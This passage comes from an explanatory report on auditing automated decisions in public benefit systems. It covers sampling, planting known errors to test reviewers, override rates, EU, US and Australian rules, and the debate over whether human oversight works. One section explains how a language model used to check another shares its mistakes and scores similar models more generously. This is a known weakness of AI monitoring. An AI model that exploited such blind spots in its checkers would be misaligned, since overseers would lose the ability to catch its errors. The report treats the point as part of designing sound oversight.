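A random sample may also contain very few people from a small group. Only about two of 59 cases from HMRC's 2025 rollout would have come from Northern Ireland. Auditors can take extra cases from groups they are worried about, then give those cases less weight when they calculate the overall rate. VA OIG did this with claims involving high blood pressure in its audit of survivors' claims. The department objected that VA OIG had wrongly found these claims more prone to error. VA OIG replied that it had made no such finding and had sampled more of them only to test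 an early suspicion.

The number of cases an agency must check depends on how well its auditors recognise errors. If they recognise only half, the agency needs 119 cases instead of 59 to detect a 5% error rate. If they recognise none, no sample is large enough. A larger sample would not have helped at the VA, where internal reviewers passed faulty summary sheets.

### Planting known errors

An agency can measure how well its reviewers work by giving them some files that it knows are wrong. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Software testers have long used a similar method, which also estimates how many real errors remain:

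estimated real errors = real errors caught × (planted errors / planted errors caught)

Suppose an agency plants 50 files containing errors and its reviewers catch 20 of them, along with 30 real errors. The reviewers seem to catch 40% of errors, so there were probably about 75 real ones, of which they missed 45. With only 50 planted files, the real total could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 115. The estimate also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are easier, such as a birth date in 2087, the agency will overestimate the share of real errors its reviewers catch and underestimate how many they miss.

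Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Part of this effect may come from people answering too quickly. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Wolfe and colleagues found that it persisted in later experiments with harder images. In those experiments, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards.

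These experiments involved looking at pictures, which is a different skill from reading a benefit file. There is much less evidence that planted errors improve reviews of files, although they would still measure how well reviewers catch errors. If one file in 100 is planted, reviewers spend only about 1% of their time on planted files. The agency also has to make sure that a planted file never leads to a real letter or payment, and staff may resent the practice if managers use the results to punish individuals. It would be wise to tell reviewers that some files are planted and to use the results mainly to judge the process. If every reviewer misses the same planted error, the screen or the instructions are probably at fault.

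### Tracking overrides

Agencies can easily record how often officials overrule the software, but two offices with the same rate can have very different results. Each office might handle 10,000 cases, with the software wrong in 500 of them and officials overruling it 500 times. One office could still correct far more of the errors than the other, because officials can also overrule the software when it is right.

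| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that officials corrected | 400 | 50 |
| Right outputs that officials spoiled | 100 | 450 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 200 | 900 |

Office A and Office B both have an override rate of 5%. Office A's officials remove more than half of the errors, while Office B would do better without any review. Experts need to examine some of the overrides and some of the accepted outputs to tell the two apart.

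Staff can introduce errors when they override software. FedScoop's *VA OIG* reports that a dozen improper overrides of the VA's claims software led to more than $67,000 in wrongful disability payments and medical costs. The inspectors blamed missing justifications and weak oversight of the software. We can't tell from these cases how often staff override the software correctly, but they show why an agency should not treat every override as a success.

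Some officials are good at judging when to override an automated system. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a predictive model gave staff a risk score for each call. A technical fault had caused the software to show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding a high score needed a supervisor's approval. They had their own evidence to check the score against, including the caller's account and the family's records. This is among the more encouraging results about human review in public services, and the conditions were close to those that expert checking requires.

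An agency should also watch for sudden changes in the number of overrides. If overrides triple in a week, an update may have broken something, or the software may be handling a new group of claimants badly. If managers set a target for overrides, staff would adjust their behaviour to meet it, and the number would no longer be a reliable sign of problems.

### Whether a second AI model can replace the expert

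Experts are scarce and expensive, so agencies will be tempted to have one language model check another. A second model is useful for catching some errors, such as a wrong date or a quotation that does not appear in the cited document, but it will miss many of the mistakes the two models share.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for those models' capability. They also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. If an agency replaces both of its models with better ones, the checker might therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

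In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models graded answers to difficult questions, including some about business and finance. The models were much worse at grading answers to questions they could not answer themselves. They did much better when given a correct answer written by a person. A small model with good reference answers agreed with human experts more than a much stronger model that relied on answers written by AI, so a weaker checker may do better than a stronger one if it has more reliable evidence.

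Both studies used older models, and current ones can solve many problems that those could not. But a more capable model still cannot supply missing evidence, such as the cleaner's payslip.

Using a second model to choose cases for the expert is much easier to defend. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 decisions are wrong, and the second model flags 60% of the wrong ones and 3% of the right ones. Experts would receive 5,850 files, of which 3,000, or 51%, contain an error. In a random sample, only 5% would, so experts would find about ten times as many errors per hour with the flagged files.

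But 2,000 errors would remain among the 94,150 decisions that the checker passed. The agency would need to audit about 140 of those at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Without that audit, it could mistake the absence of flags for proof that those decisions were right. On these figures, a second model can do much of the expert's searching for errors, but an expert would still need to judge a random sample.

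### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the most detailed rules on these checks. Its high-risk category includes AI used to decide eligibility for essential public benefits, for most credit scoring, and to price life and health insurance. For these systems, Article 10 requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Article 14 requires developers to design the systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias and override them. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

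These duties do not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for these uses. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make systems already in use comply, or less time if they significantly change the design. One reason for the delay was late technical standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

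The same amendment widens an exception for bias testing, so organisations that use AI may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct discrimination. This could help an agency find out whether its model wrongly flags one group more often than others, though the amendment does not require this testing.

The right to an explanation may not yet apply to benefit systems. Article 86 entitles people to learn what part a high-risk system played in a decision that harmed them, and the main reasons for the decision. It covers decisions in which a person took part, as the guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out. The postponement does not mention this article, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026, going by the dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But the rule that classifies benefit systems as high-risk does not apply until December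 2027. An agency could argue that the right does not cover these systems before then, and a court may have to settle the point.

The Act also leaves out some older technology. Its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, which would probably exclude Robodebt's averaging. The boundary is unclear because the 2026 amendment lists "symbolic AI and expert systems" among its technologies. De Troya and colleagues report that the Dutch city using the rule-based Avola system has taken the cautious view and labels it high-risk in its public register.

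The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this broadly in a December 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, the rule might still apply when an agency has an official confirm whatever a score implies.

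In February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that a customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how her data had been used. A phone company had refused her a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that a mathematical formula alone would not be enough, and suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result. Telling the cleaner in the earlier example "you would have qualified if you earned less than this each week" would have revealed the payroll mistake immediately. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, which could affect how far these rulings reach.

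### American and Australian rules

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memo M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who operate them, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to comply or stop using noncompliant systems, but their own chief AI officers can waive the requirements.

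The memo requires more testing than many agencies have done, but it also directs them to adopt AI faster. It binds federal agencies and does not directly govern the states that run unemployment insurance and food benefits. Summaries of evidence can matter a lot, as the blood-pressure sheets show, but a tool that only produces them could fall outside the definition if an agency decides that the summary is not a principal basis for the decision.

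Caputo proposes a stronger incentive for agencies to find errors, which is expensive work they now have reason to avoid because a published error rate invites lawsuits. Each agency would keep a dossier on every AI system it uses in its decisions, covering the system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. Courts would then defer to agencies that had properly audited their systems. But a judge could mistake a thorough dossier for a good system; the VA's internal review of its summary sheets, for example, would have looked excellent in a dossier.

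Australia's Robodebt inquiry recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, a body to audit them, and independent expert scrutiny of the rules that agencies write into software. The government accepted the inquiry's recommendations, some only in principle, and began consulting on a framework in November 2024. A more modest reform takes effect on 10 December 2026, requiring organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, to state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make or substantially help to make, and what personal information the programs use.

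This reform covers any computer program, so it applies to simple rule-based systems like Robodebt as well as to AI. But it would probably not have stopped Robodebt, because people already knew that the department was comparing their income with tax records, and many of them complained. They needed someone with authority to check the averaging rule against the statute, which is much closer to what the inquiry recommended.

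### Whether requiring human oversight makes things worse

Most of these laws rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. Ben Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that this is a serious error. He compared 41 policies that call for such oversight with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. By promising a safeguard that does not work, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems. They also shift blame from the officials who chose the system to the front-line staff who failed to correct it.

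Green would require an agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate at all before adopting one, and to provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

HMRC's defence of its child benefit exercise supports Green's concern. HMRC stressed that staff had decided on each suspension, but those staff could not interpret the payroll records, so the process was less safe than HMRC made it sound.

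His critics mostly accept the evidence but draw a different conclusion. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that oversight can work if the person has enough power over the system, access to the relevant information, self-control and the right intentions. An agency can test for and improve most of these. Staff at the Allegheny hotline, for example, had independent information and used it. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, would design oversight assuming that overseers may be incompetent or biased, and would have others check them.

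Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person, who may also be there to take responsibility, explain a decision or treat someone with dignity. A caseworker who rarely spots a wrong calculation may still help a frightened claimant. Lawmakers should therefore say which job they want the person to do, since someone who is good at one may be poor at another.

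Green's alternative has practical problems too. Public review works only if outsiders can understand what they are reviewing, and the Dutch city's register was not enough for that. When de Troya and colleagues brought city staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups together to map the Avola system, they identified dangers the register did not reveal, including people being unable to contest wrong decisions. But this mapping took a series of workshops and interviews for one system, and the register lists 18 in use. A city could perhaps do this for its few riskiest systems.

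Green would allow human oversight that an agency has shown to work, and his critics want agencies to test it, so they differ mainly over what should happen before that testing is done. Under the AI Act, an agency can appoint trained overseers with authority to intervene, but the articles on oversight don't expressly require it to measure how many errors they catch. Green has the better argument here. Planting 50 wrong files to test reviewers costs very little compared with building a benefits system, so an agency that relies on human review to justify its software has no good reason not to find out whether the review works.

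If reviewers catch only 20 of the 50 errors, Green would first ask whether the agency should use the software at all, while his critics would give the reviewers better evidence and more time. The answer depends partly on how many people the old process wronged. If the software gets 4% of cases wrong, and reviewers catch 40% of those errors without changing any correct decisions to wrong ones, 2.4% of decisions will still be wrong. Even with most of the software's errors missed, that would be much better than officials who got 10% wrong.
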